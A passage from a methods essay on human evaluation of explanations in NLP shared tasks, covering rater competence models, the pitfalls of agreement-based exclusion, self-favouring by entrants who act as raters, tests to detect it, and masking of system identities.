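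Another check recalculates the agreement coefficient with each rater left out in turn. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 people who graded how well documents answered search queries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.571 with everyone included and between 0.554 and 0.581 with any one person left out, so no single rater was responsible for the modest agreement. With 46 raters, though, one person would have to be very unusual to change alpha much, and this check can't detect a group of ten who all misread the instructions.

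### Weighting raters by competence

Researchers don't have to choose between counting a rater fully and not at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their application was medical records. Applied to explanations, the method works like this:

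1. Take a first guess at the right score for each explanation, such as the most common one.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses, and estimate how often that rater gives each score when the right score is 0, when it is 1, and so on.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each score is for each explanation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If $p_c$ is the share of explanations whose right score is $c$, and $e_j(x\mid c)$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives score $x$ to such an explanation, step 3 uses

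$$P(\text{right score is }c)\;\propto\; p_c\prod_j e_j(x_j\mid c)$$

Suppose half of all explanations are adequate. Rater A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A calls an explanation inadequate, and B and C call it adequate. The odds that it is inadequate are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4$$

or 80%, so A outweighs the two weaker raters. Their votes still count, since without them the probability would be 90%. The method can even use a rater who reads the scale backwards, because someone who is wrong every time is as informative as someone who is always right.

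A full table of error rates for every rater takes a lot of data to estimate. MACE, a program that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, describe, uses a simpler model. Each rater has a competence $\theta$, the probability of trying on any given item. A rater who tries always gives the right answer. A rater who doesn't try picks from a personal set of habits $\xi$, such as mostly clicking the first option. So

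$$P(\text{answers }x\mid\text{right answer is }c)=\theta\,[x=c]+(1-\theta)\,\xi_x$$

where $[x=c]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Take a rater with a competence of 0.8 who, when not trying, clicks "adequate" 90% of the time. This person calls 98% of adequate explanations adequate, but also 18% of inadequate ones. "Inadequate" is therefore the more informative answer, because the rater gives it to 82% of inadequate explanations and only 2% of adequate ones.

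Hovy and colleagues accept that people who try still make mistakes. They kept the assumption so that the model would have few quantities to estimate. They tested it on three language tasks for which expert answers existed, and measured how well different scores tracked the share of items each worker got right:

| Score for each rater | Does one text follow from another? | Which event came first? | Which sense does a word have? |
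|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentage agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE competence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. Kappa did badly on word senses because nearly everyone correctly chose the same few labels (the prevalence effect). MACE's answers were only slightly more accurate than a simple majority vote, with 93% correct instead of 90% on the first task, 94% instead of 93% on the second, and no improvement on the third. The gain was larger on simulated data in which most raters clicked at random or always chose the first label.

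These results come from tasks with right answers and mostly competent workers. When people rate how convincing an explanation is, such a model still assumes that one score is right and infers it mainly from the scores most raters gave.

### The case for removing dissenters

Agreement filtering removes raters whose scores disagree with the others'. The reasoning is that careful raters agree with each other, so a rater who disagrees is probably careless, and removing that rater should bring the average closer to the truth.

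How much careful raters agree depends on the question. They should all agree that an explanation contains a factual error if it says that Paris is in Spain. But the doctoral students in Loakman and Lin's study, who were presumably careful, had an alpha of 0.35. Schmidt and colleagues hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, paid them $35 an hour and tested their attention, and still got an alpha of 0.571.

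*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) summarises three causes of variation that Barbara Plank identified in 2022. People may disagree, they may judge from different perspectives, or the item may leave out information and have several plausible answers. For example, the explanation "She was late because of the strike" might satisfy a reader who knows about the strike and puzzle one who doesn't. Neither reader is careless, and the average of their ratings is a better guide to the public's response than either rating alone.

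Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue that assuming a single right label oversimplifies many tasks. Their system, CrowdTruth, scores raters by how much they agree with other raters but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items.

Researchers can settle part of this dispute by deciding what they want to know. Declerck and colleagues describe a distinction that Paul Röttger and colleagues drew between prescriptive and descriptive studies. In a prescriptive study, raters apply a single view set out in the guidelines, so a rater who departs from it has made a mistake. In a descriptive study, the researchers want to learn what different people think. Questions about factual errors suit the prescriptive approach. Questions about plausibility are closer to the descriptive one, and for them the premise that careful raters agree is often false.

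### Who disagrees, and who clicks

Disagreement with other raters is weak evidence of carelessness, even if most careful raters agree. Suppose 15 of 100 raters are careless, and a filter based on agreement flags 80% of the careless raters and 20% of the careful ones. It would flag 12 careless raters and 17 careful ones.

Careless raters may not disagree much with other raters. When most explanations are adequate, someone who marks them all adequate without reading them can have higher percentage agreement than an honest rater, as in the invented Study 1, although their kappa would be 0.

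*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test with real raters. The test required datasets that identified careless raters and kept their answers, and only two of 22 were suitable. In one, 123 people judged 350 texts for harmful language, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the raters as spammers after several quality checks. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were marked as spammers.

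Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth's quality score and by average kappa, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Most spammers looked like the other raters. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, which made them less random than honest raters. The methods were better at finding simulated spammers who clicked at random, so tests with simulated data can overstate how useful the methods are.

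A rater who applies few labels can also seem to disagree with the others. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes one who gave a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items and rarely added a second emotion. The same could happen if researchers ask raters to tick every fault in an explanation. A rater who ticks only serious faults will differ from one who ticks them all, even if both noticed the same faults.

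Newer models are designed to separate dissent from carelessness. *NUTMEG* (2025) allows groups of raters to have different right answers. Its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, and were about as good for the minority group as for the majority. Older models grew less accurate about the minority's answers as the groups diverged, and could give good raters low competence scores. But *NUTMEG* can't distinguish dissent from spam when too few members of the minority rate an item, which is likely to be a problem for studies with only three raters per explanation.

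### Does removal improve the scores?

Some raters click at random, and keeping their ratings makes differences between systems look smaller. If a tenth of the ratings on ComVE's scale are random, a true gap of 0.50 between two systems appears as 0.45. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters in the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used, so a policy of never removing anyone is hard to defend.

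However, their results suggest that filtering raters by how they label soon does more harm than good. They compared the average label from the remaining raters with the average from the known non-spammers. Every method eventually moved the first average away from the second. On the survey of crowdworkers, removing fewer than 5% of raters changed little, and removing more increased the error. CrowdTruth did worst on the harmful-language data, even though it allows for ambiguous items.

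The filters were also poor at identifying spammers. Labelling everyone honest would have been correct for 85% of the raters of harmful language and 81% of the crowdworkers in the survey. No method beat that baseline on the survey. On harmful language, MACE and kappa did slightly better than the baseline, but only when they removed under 10% of raters, and they did best at about 4%, or five people. Removing 19 people, the actual number of spammers, would have excluded many honest raters and kept many spammers.

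Neither dataset contains explanations, and the quality checks may have labelled some honest raters as spammers. This is still the most direct evidence available, and both tasks resemble plausibility ratings because honest people can disagree on the answers. Suppose eight of ten raters give an explanation a 3, and two who know the subject give it a 0. Removing those two raises the average from 2.4 to 3.0, which makes it less accurate if a fifth of readers would also see the problem.

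### Why filtered agreement proves nothing

Researchers sometimes remove the raters who disagree most and then report agreement among the rest as evidence that the scores are reliable. A small example shows what is wrong with this. Three people judge four explanations, where 1 means adequate and 0 means inadequate:

| Rater | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
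| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raters A and B agree on all four items, and rater C agrees with each of them on two. The pairwise agreement rates are therefore 100%, 50% and 50%, which average 67%. If the researchers remove C, agreement rises to 100%.

Now suppose that C was right on all four items, while A and B were right on only two each because they missed a false claim in explanation 2 and misread explanation 3, which was sound. The raters' average accuracy was then 67%. Removing C raises agreement to 100% but lowers average accuracy to 50%. Agreement would rise by the same amount if A and B had been right, because its calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

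Removing rater C doesn't change the majority verdict on any of the four explanations, but it makes all four look settled. The researchers can no longer see that the raters disagreed about explanations 2 and 3, which may need another look.

Excluding the rater who agrees least with the others raises average agreement by arithmetic alone, unless all raters agree equally. Overall agreement is the average of each rater's mean agreement with the others, so the lowest rater's mean is below it whenever the means differ. Removing that rater's pairs therefore raises the overall average. The same is true of an average of pairwise kappas. Hovy and colleagues pointed out that this process has no natural stopping point, since a researcher could keep deleting the worst outlier until only one rater remained.

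Excluding raters who disagree can greatly inflate measured agreement, even when the ratings are random. If ten people click yes or no at random on 20 items, they form 45 pairs, and the best-matching pair will typically agree on about 15 items. A researcher who kept only those two could report 75% agreement.

Weighting raters has the same problem. Given only the twelve answers in the table, MACE would assign a higher probability to A and B being competent and C not. Hovy and colleagues say that the only way to be sure whom to trust is to know the right answers in advance. MACE can also use control items with known answers. If C gets 19 of 20 control items right and A and B each get 12, the researchers have a reason to side with C that doesn't depend on counting votes.

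### Three rules in practice

In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, the researchers hired new raters to score the explanations again if alpha fell below 0.3. This kept every explanation in the study, and new raters may well help if the old ones had misunderstood the task. But repeating the scoring until agreement passes a threshold also makes it more likely to pass by chance. If a group of raters has a 40% chance of passing, at least one of three groups will pass 78% of the time.

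The threshold is also harder to reach when the explanations are good. For commonsense questions, the paper's human-written explanations had the highest average score on all five criteria, between 2.60 and 3.00 out of 3, but the lowest alpha, at 0.365. Explanations from one of the language-model methods scored as low as 1.77 on conciseness and had an alpha of 0.668. When nearly every explanation deserves a 3, a few 2s can lower alpha. A rule based on alpha may therefore require the best system's explanations to be rated again while accepting the ratings of a worse system. All seven alphas for these questions are above 0.3, but this is expected under the rule, so it is not independent evidence that the ratings are reliable.

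Stradiotti and colleagues went further and deleted explanations. After cutting the participants from 175 to 149, they removed every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, because raters had given some of them scores as far apart as 1 and 5. Their filters left 718 of the 1,050 explanations. An explanation that four people scored 5 and a fifth scored 1 would have a standard deviation of at least 1.6, so it would be removed whether the fifth person was careless or had seen a mistake.

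The researchers used the remaining explanations to train a program that withholds poor explanations from users. Deletion is defensible for training, since an average of 3 from a divided group is weak evidence of whether an explanation is good. But they also tested the program on the remaining explanations. Given one good and one poor explanation, it rated the good one higher about 64% of the time. That figure applies to explanations on which people broadly agree, and real users would also see disputed ones.

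Deleting disputed items raises agreement for the same reason that deleting dissenting raters does. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* gives an example from AffectNet, a collection of face photographs. Its creators reported much closer agreement on how positive an expression was when they looked only at images where the annotators had already agreed on the emotion. A study of explanations that did this would mostly describe explanations that are easy to rate.

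Schmidt and colleagues handled exclusion much more carefully. They tested a new automatic measure of search quality against a standard one. In 185 comparisons, exactly one of the two measures agreed with the human raters about which search results were better, and in 72.4% of these it was the new one. The researchers worked for Cohere, which sells two of the search systems in the study, so they had an interest in the outcome. A separate team recruited the raters, handled all contact with them and decided whom to exclude. That team could exclude raters for failed attention checks or low agreement, but not for anything that involved either measure.

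The study excluded one rater. When the researchers put this person's 14 reviews back, the result moved from 72.4% to 72.3%, so the exclusion didn't produce the finding, though 14 reviews could hardly have changed much beside the 933 in the study. The same check matters more when a study excludes a quarter of its raters.

Their attention check was also well designed. It used an off-topic document that already counted as irrelevant under both measures, so voiding a review that gave it a good grade couldn't help either measure. Researchers who plant errors in explanations should likewise avoid planting them all in one system's output, because raters who like that system's style would be most likely to fail the check.

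### Setting the rules in advance

A researcher who can apply or skip each of six exclusion criteria has 64 versions of the data to choose from, before setting any thresholds. Some of those versions will probably favour the researcher's own system by chance. The simplest protection is to write down the exclusion rule before anyone sees the scores.

The exclusion rule has to be exact. Stradiotti and colleagues say in the main text that they removed people who failed an attention check, but in the appendix that they removed those who failed more than one. Even their numerical limit, a standard deviation of 1.25, can be applied in two ways. Four 5s and a 2 have a standard deviation of 1.20 if the researcher divides by the number of scores, and 1.34 if they divide by one less, as many statistics programs do by default.

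Thresholds for excluding raters should also be based on whether their work is adequate rather than how they rank against each other. The SuperGLUE paper, which introduced a set of language tests for AI systems, measured human performance on six of the tasks using only workers who had scored at or above the median in training. Such a rule excludes nearly half of any group, even if all its members do good work.

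Control items and checks on speed should come first, since they don't depend on what other raters said. Researchers can then measure agreement among everyone who passed and report that figure, along with the figure for all raters. If they also remove people for low agreement, they should give the results both ways. Here is an invented comparison of two systems:

| Raters included | System X | System Y |
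|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Without 5 who failed control items | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| Also without the 6 with the lowest agreement | 2.02 | 2.11 |

The full table shows that Y's lead depends on excluding six people who passed every control item, so the study can't establish which system is better. A paper that reported only the last row would present Y as the winner. Publishing each rater's individual scores, as Declerck and colleagues recommend, lets readers try other exclusion rules.

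Low agreement is still worth investigating. A researcher can reread the explanations on which the rater differed most from the others, show the rater a few of them again and ask for the reasons behind the scores. If the rater thought 0 was the best score, the researcher has grounds for correcting or dropping that person's ratings, provided the exclusion rule allowed for it. The rater may instead report an error in the explanation, such as a citation of a law that was never passed, which the researcher can check.

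## Entrants as raters and how they can raise their own scores

Exclusion rules are poor at catching a careful rater who wants one system to win. In some competitions the entrants score each other's systems, which gives every rater a reason to score their own system higher, or its rivals lower, than a disinterested person would (self-favouring). The evidence on self-favouring comes from machine translation, fact-checking and laboratory games, so it applies only indirectly to explanations.

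### Why entrants do the scoring

Entrants know the task well and rate for free. WMT, a machine translation competition that has run every year since 2006, relied on them from the start. Koehn and Monz had no money to pay raters, so they asked the 14 teams to share the work (*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, 2006). Entrants and other volunteers spent about 180 hours on it. For each sentence, a rater saw translations from five randomly chosen systems, in random order, and scored each one from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept.

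Koehn and Monz also had a recusal rule, which barred entrants from scoring any system from their own institution. A rule covering only a rater's own system would have let raters score their colleagues' work, because the University of Edinburgh had entered two systems, one of them Koehn's own, and a university in Catalonia had entered three.

A year later the organisers expected eight hours from each participant. Koehn (2007) reports in *Evaluating Evaluation* that more than 100 judges, including students on a course, spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgements, about 15 seconds each. Callison-Burch (2009), in *judging edited machine translation output*, had to remind groups three days before a deadline that they might still have hours left to complete, so some of the work was probably rushed.

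By 2018, the amount of work required of a team depended on how many main systems it submitted. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, asked for eight hours of rating, or about 1,600 translations, per system. This divides the work fairly, but the teams with the most systems in the competition also supply the most ratings.

The researchers who took part were good raters. The organisers damaged some of the translations by swapping in an unrelated phrase, then checked whether each rater scored the damaged versions significantly lower than the originals. Among researchers, 93% passed, compared with 37% of workers on Mechanical Turk. For translation into Chinese, the figures were 91% and 10%. But the check can't show that a rater is impartial, because an entrant who favours one system will still notice a damaged sentence.

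Impartiality is a particular worry for languages that few raters speak. Only researchers scored the translations from English into Czech, and the winning system came from Charles University in Prague, where researchers are likely to speak Czech. The win was probably deserved, since the same system also came first from Czech into English, where 74 of the 104 raters who passed the check were crowdworkers. A competition to explain Czech court rulings might have no second set of scores from outside raters to check the result against.

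WMT has since moved towards professional raters. In 2020 and 2021 its organisers used linguists as well as entrants and crowdworkers. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) then had professional translators rescore the top 2020 systems in two language pairs. The translators saw whole documents and marked specific errors instead of giving an overall impression.

Freitag and colleagues wanted more accurate scores, but their method should also reduce self-favouring. Hired translators usually have no system in the competition, and other people can check whether the errors they mark are real. The drawback is the cost, which was the reason for using entrants as raters.

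### Cheating and honest preference

Entrants who act as raters can cheat by inflating their own scores or marking down their rivals. Suppose entrants had scored the explanations in ComVE, and one entrant's system had written "John did not put an elephant into the fridge." The entrant could give this bare negation a 2 instead of a 1 and defend the choice, because the rubric allows either score. The entrant could just as easily take a point off a rival's good explanation for a few unnecessary words.

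Other entrants favour their own systems without meaning to. A team that spent a year making its explanations short probably believes that short explanations are better, so its members could score every explanation honestly and still rank their own system first.

Researchers can use the scores to help distinguish a sincere preference from cheating. A rater who sincerely prefers short explanations will also reward a rival's short explanations, whereas a cheat has no reason to. Organisers can correct much of a sincere preference by stating in the guidelines how raters should treat length. Clearer guidelines will do little to stop a cheat, though they will make some of the cheat's scores harder to defend.

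Recusal doesn't remove a sincere preference either. A team that likes short explanations can no longer raise its own system's score, but it will still mark down long-winded rivals, which helps its own system by comparison.

### Five entrants, one of them biased

Suppose five entrants each supply one rater, and every rater scores every system on ComVE's 0-to-3 scale. Every system deserves 2.0. Entrant A's rater is biased, and the other four are honest.

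| What happens | A's system | Each rival | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A's rater adds 1 to A's system | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| A's rater also takes 0.5 off each rival | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| The same, with recusal | 2.0 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| The same, with recusal and centring | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the second row, A's system gets one 3 and four 2s, which average 2.2. In the third, each rival gets one 1.5 and four 2s, which average 1.9.

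Recusal removes the 3, so A's system returns to 2.0. But each rival also loses its own entrant's rating, which leaves it with four. The 1.5 now counts for a quarter of each rival's average instead of a fifth, so the rivals fall slightly further, to 1.875, and A still wins.

A's rater doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. Under recusal, an honest rater who is simply harsh lowers the score of every system except their own. Koehn and Monz found large differences in harshness, with average scores for fluency ranging from 2.33 for one judge to 3.67 for another. They dealt with this by centring, which means shifting each judge's scores up or down so that every judge has the same average. If $x$ is a raw score and $\bar{x}_j$ is judge $j$'s average, then on their scale from 1 to 5

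$$\text{centred score}=x+(3-\bar{x}_j)$$

In the five-entrant example, the common average would be 2.0. After recusal, A's rater has given four scores of 1.5, so centring adds 0.5 to each and removes A's lead.

Centring needs recusal to work. Without it, A's rater gives A's own system a 3 and gives four 1.5s, for an average of 1.8. Centring adds 0.2 to all five scores, so A's lead is still 0.3.

Centring also fails when the rater singles out one rival. Suppose that after recusal A's rater takes a whole point off B and scores C, D and E honestly. These four scores average 1.75, so centring adds 0.25 to each. B ends up with 1.81, A with 2.0, and C, D and E with 2.06. The rater has unintentionally raised three rivals' scores, but the tactic is still worthwhile if B was the only serious competitor.

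The combination also slightly distorts honest scores. If A's system deserved 3.0 and the rest deserved 2.0, A's rater would be the only one who never saw the best system. Centring would correct that rater's lower average as if it were harshness, shrinking A's true lead from 1.0 to 0.94. This error is usually small compared with the error from leaving harsh raters uncorrected.

Organisers could instead drop the highest and lowest score for each system before averaging. In the example without recusal, this removes the 3 for A and the 1.5s for the rivals, and every system gets 2.0. But it works only if at most one rater is biased against the same system. If two raters each give B a 1.5, one of those scores remains and B gets 1.83.

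### How people behave when they compete

The best way to cheat depends on how the organisers combine the scores. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that when organisers average the ratings, an entrant gains most by giving every rival the lowest possible score, however good their own system is. Centring the scores prevents this, because a rater who gives every rival a 0 then has no effect on the order. With centred scores or rankings, an entrant who cheats has to choose which rivals to harm.

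Stelmakh and colleagues studied how quickly people work this out by having 55 students from a graduate AI course play a game. Each game had 20 players with different values from 1 to 20. A player knew their own value and the values of four others, and had to rank those four. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to finish higher themselves.

In the first round, half of the students whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. Another 37% put their closest competitors last, which helps a player of any value. By the fourth round, after feedback and a hint about the rules, 96% were putting their closest competitors last. The students were told to cheat, so the results show that people need little practice to find a method that still works after centring, but not how many researchers would cheat unprompted.

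People also mark down rivals without being told to. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, found that competition made reviews less fair and lowered agreement between reviewers, although it also led to more varied and innovative work. One of the researchers describes the set-up in The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. In the laboratory, 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, a reviewer scored three images by other people from 0 to 10. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for their creators.

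In one version of the game, every displayed image earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, successful artists shared the reward, and some reviewers deliberately gave low scores to images competing for the same exhibition as their own.

The game already had two of the usual safeguards. Nobody could review their own image, and reviewers didn't know who had drawn the others. Neither stopped reviewers from marking down rivals, because they only had to know that an image came from a rival, and the choice of exhibition revealed that. An entrant who scores explanations under a recusal rule also knows that every explanation they score comes from a rival.

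The researchers also had 620 people on Mechanical Turk rate the images independently. By these ratings, the competitive version rejected many more good images than the other version but accepted fewer poor ones. Participants may have marked down drawings more than they would explanations, because they have no rubric for a good drawing and can easily justify a low score. But researchers entering a competition in their own field may care more about winning than the participants cared about a small payment.

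Entrants could also trade favours. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, members of six research laboratories submitted solutions to problems and reviewed each other's. When participants could see each other's identities, each solution a participant accepted raised the chance that others would accept that participant's next one by about 2%. When identities were hidden, accepting more solutions made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, since the first result only just reached significance and each version of the experiment had 25 participants, but it gives organisers a reason to hide from entrants whose work they are scoring.

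### Why agreement filtering misses it

An entrant who is biased about only one system scores the others normally, so their average distance from the group's scores stays small and filtering raters by agreement may not catch them.

Suppose each rater scores 100 explanations, 20 from each of five systems. An honest rater's scores are typically half a point above or below the average of the others. Here are two other raters who have the same random variation as well as a fault:

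| Rater | Distance on own system's 20 | Distance on the other 80 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds 1 to their own system | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Takes 0.7 off everything | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A filter that removes the rater with the largest distance would remove the harsh one, whose scores lower every system equally and don't affect the order. It would keep the biased one, who gave their own system a lead of 0.2. The bias is even harder to see with more systems. With 14, the biased rater's average distance would be only 0.54.

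Filtering can make the result worse if several entrants mark down the same system. If four of them do this to the strongest system, their scores for it will agree. An honest fifth rater will then have the largest distance, and the filter will remove the only fair score.

### Comparing entrants' scores with everyone else's

A more direct test compares the score that each entrant gives their own system with the average score that others give it. A generous rater will score their own system above that average even without favouring it, so the test also needs to subtract the difference between that entrant's scores for rival systems and other raters' scores for those systems.

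Let $x_{js}$ be the average score that entrant $j$ gives to system $s$, and let $\bar{x}_s$ be the average for that system from raters other than $j$ and the system's own entrant. With $m$ systems, the measure of self-favouring is

$$F_j=(x_{jj}-\bar{x}_j)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{s\neq j}(x_{js}-\bar{x}_s)$$

For the biased rater in the five-entrant example, who gave their own system a 3 and each rival a 1.5, this is $(3-2)-(1.5-2)=1.5$. Here are three invented entrants with less obvious scores:

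| Entrant | Own score for own system | Others' score for it | Difference | Average difference for rivals | Self-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Q | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| R | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Q is generous to everyone, which makes Q look almost as biased as P. R is much harsher on rivals than on their own system, but seems modest because they score their own system lower than others do.

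The test needs a fair amount of data. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 around the true score and five raters score 100 explanations from each system, the standard error of $F$ is about 0.10. That is small enough to detect the biases of P and R, but not a bias of 0.1. With 13 explanations per system, the standard error would be about 0.28. Honest raters also have favourite systems, so a researcher should check how often raters show an equally strong preference for a system that isn't theirs.

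Under a recusal rule, entrants don't score their own systems, so organisers can't run this test. Organisers could collect those scores and leave them out of the results. But entrants who know the scores won't count have little reason to inflate them, so the test would mainly detect sincere preference for their own systems.

Stelmakh and colleagues devised a test that works with recusal, for competitions in which entrants rank each other's work:

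1. Find the final position of each entrant's own work.
2. Compare it with the average position it would have had if that entrant had ranked the others at random.
3. Add up the differences for all entrants.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with the works randomly reassigned to different entrants. If the real total is more favourable than nearly all the others, entrants' rankings are helping their own work more than chance would explain.

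The researchers tried the test on the students' rankings, with and without a set of impartial rankings for comparison. The table shows how often the test detected the manipulation.

| Round | With impartial rankings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

Impartial rankings made a huge difference to the test in the first four rounds, when students believed that their competitors were honest. Without them, the test judged each student's ranking against those of other cheats, and a trick that beats honest players may not beat cheats. In the fifth round, the students knew that they were playing each other, and the test did badly with or without impartial rankings. The researchers attributed this to an unlucky draw of who ranked whom.

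A competition can therefore learn a lot from a small group of outside raters, even if they can't score everything. But a positive result wouldn't prove that anyone cheated, because the test assumes that entrants' honest opinions are unrelated to which work is their own. A team that sincerely prefers its own style violates that assumption.

### AVeriTeC 2024

AVeriTeC, a fact-checking competition, used entrants as raters in 2024. Each system received real claims, found evidence on them and gave a verdict on each. One claim was that the US had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. The evidence showed that emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 but rose 3.4% in 2018, and the verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The raters scored this kind of evidence, not explanations. The organisers had dropped an earlier requirement to justify each verdict in writing.

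For the human evaluation in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the organisers invited 16 of the 21 teams to take part, and 13 did. Each team rated 30 samples of evidence from other teams and none of its own. Five of the 30 were control items, for which the organisers already had labels.

The 13 teams returned 389 annotations, one short of the full number. The organisers filtered out items, but no raters, in two steps. They first removed samples that raters had called empty, incomprehensible or completely irrelevant to the claim, which left 344. They then removed 66 ratings of control items, which left 278. (Thirteen teams with five control items each should have produced at most 65, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

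Removing irrelevant evidence makes weak systems look better than they are, because when a system finds useless evidence, the sample drops out of its average instead of lowering it.

Raters scored the remaining evidence from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the published counts, and their correlation with the automatic score for evidence, which measures word overlap with reference evidence.

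| Criterion | What earns a high rating | Average rating | Correlation with automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Covers the content of the reference evidence | 3.07 | 0.005 |
| Coherence | Makes sense as a whole | 3.74 | 0.076 |
| Repetition | Repeats little | 3.42 | 0.117 |
| Consistency | Has no conflicting information | 3.83 | 0.039 |
| Relevance | Bears on the claim | 4.00 | 0.008 |

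The correlations are close to zero. With 278 ratings, even the highest is just short of statistical significance. Much of this is probably due to the automatic score, which has the same weakness as BLEU. One piece of evidence got a high automatic score although its numbers contradicted the reference, and another got a low automatic score but a 5 from the rater on every criterion.

Careless or biased raters could also have lowered the correlations, though the raters showed some sign of paying attention. They judged each claim themselves from the evidence alone. When they decided that the evidence supported the claim, the system had given the same verdict 76% of the time, which random clicking would be unlikely to produce.

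Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the human ratings and the automatic score ranked the systems similarly, with minor shifts, but warn that the sample was small. If the 278 ratings were spread evenly, each system had about 13, and the standard error of its average coverage rating would be about 0.36. The ratings could therefore separate strong systems from weak ones but not close competitors.

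Entrants in AVeriTeC 2024 had little reason to mark each other down, because the official ranking used only the automatic score. A more likely problem is that they sincerely preferred submissions like their own. The six highest-ranked systems submitted more than nine pieces of evidence per claim on average, while several others submitted about three. A team that had chosen to submit three might honestly find ten repetitive. AVeriTeC 2024 shows that entrants will rate each other's submissions, but it is a poor test of whether they would be fair if their ratings decided the winner.

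### Telling entrants who will score them

A team can take these risks into account only if it knows who the raters will be. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of researchers about such competitions, which got 167 usable responses. Of these, 70.6% thought organisers should always say in advance whether entrants will take part in human evaluation. Another 28% had never come across the situation and had no opinion, so only about 1% disagreed.

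The question was about disclosure, so the result doesn't show that researchers object to entrants acting as raters. About 60% leaned towards letting organisers enter their own competitions, which is a similar overlap, and some feared that a ban would discourage people from organising them. Several commenters said the overlap was acceptable if the organisers were open about it.

Organisers often don't seem to have said whether the people who annotated the data could also enter. When asked whether competitions had made this clear, 66% of respondents leaned towards "never". The survey had no "not sure" option, and many respondents said in comments that they weren't sure. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints.

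Parra Escartín and colleagues turned the responses into a checklist for organisers. It includes a question about whether organisers, annotators and evaluators can enter the competition, but none about whether evaluators may score their own systems or whether the organisers will publish each rater's scores with the rater's team attached. Without those scores and team labels, nobody outside the competition can run either of the tests for self-favouring.

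## Masking who produced each explanation

Even with recusal and centring, an entrant can still single out one strong rival for low scores. Masking is meant to prevent this by hiding which system produced each explanation. It also helps with raters who have no system in the competition, because they may expect an explanation to be good if they know a famous model wrote it.

### The procedure

Masking needs a coordinator who will not score anything. The steps are:

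1. Remove the names of systems, teams and models from the explanations, and from file names and page titles.
2. Give every explanation a neutral code. Numbers such as 417 are safer than letters, because "A" can suggest a top grade.
3. Shuffle the order separately for each rater and each item.
4. Strip formatting that gives the source away, such as one system's bullet points, using the same program on every system's output.
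5. Keep the key, which links codes to systems, away from everyone who scores or analyses the ratings.
6. Apply the exclusion rules and record who is out. Only then should the coordinator open the key.

Here is part of an invented key for systems X, Y and Z:

| Rater and item | Shown first | Shown second | Shown third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, elephant statement | 417 (Y) | 082 (X) | 655 (Z) |
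| Rater 2, elephant statement | 290 (X) | 731 (Z) | 548 (Y) |
| Rater 1, chocolate statement | 903 (Z) | 164 (Y) | 376 (X) |

The last step matters because excluding raters can change which system scores highest. Researchers who don't know which codes belong to their own system can't choose exclusions that favor it.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) followed much of this procedure in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, which is also a chapter of the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They tested CLUE, a method that explains why a model is unsure of a verdict by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. For example, the model judged it false that ancient civilisations had built pyramids in Antarctica, but with only 44% certainty.

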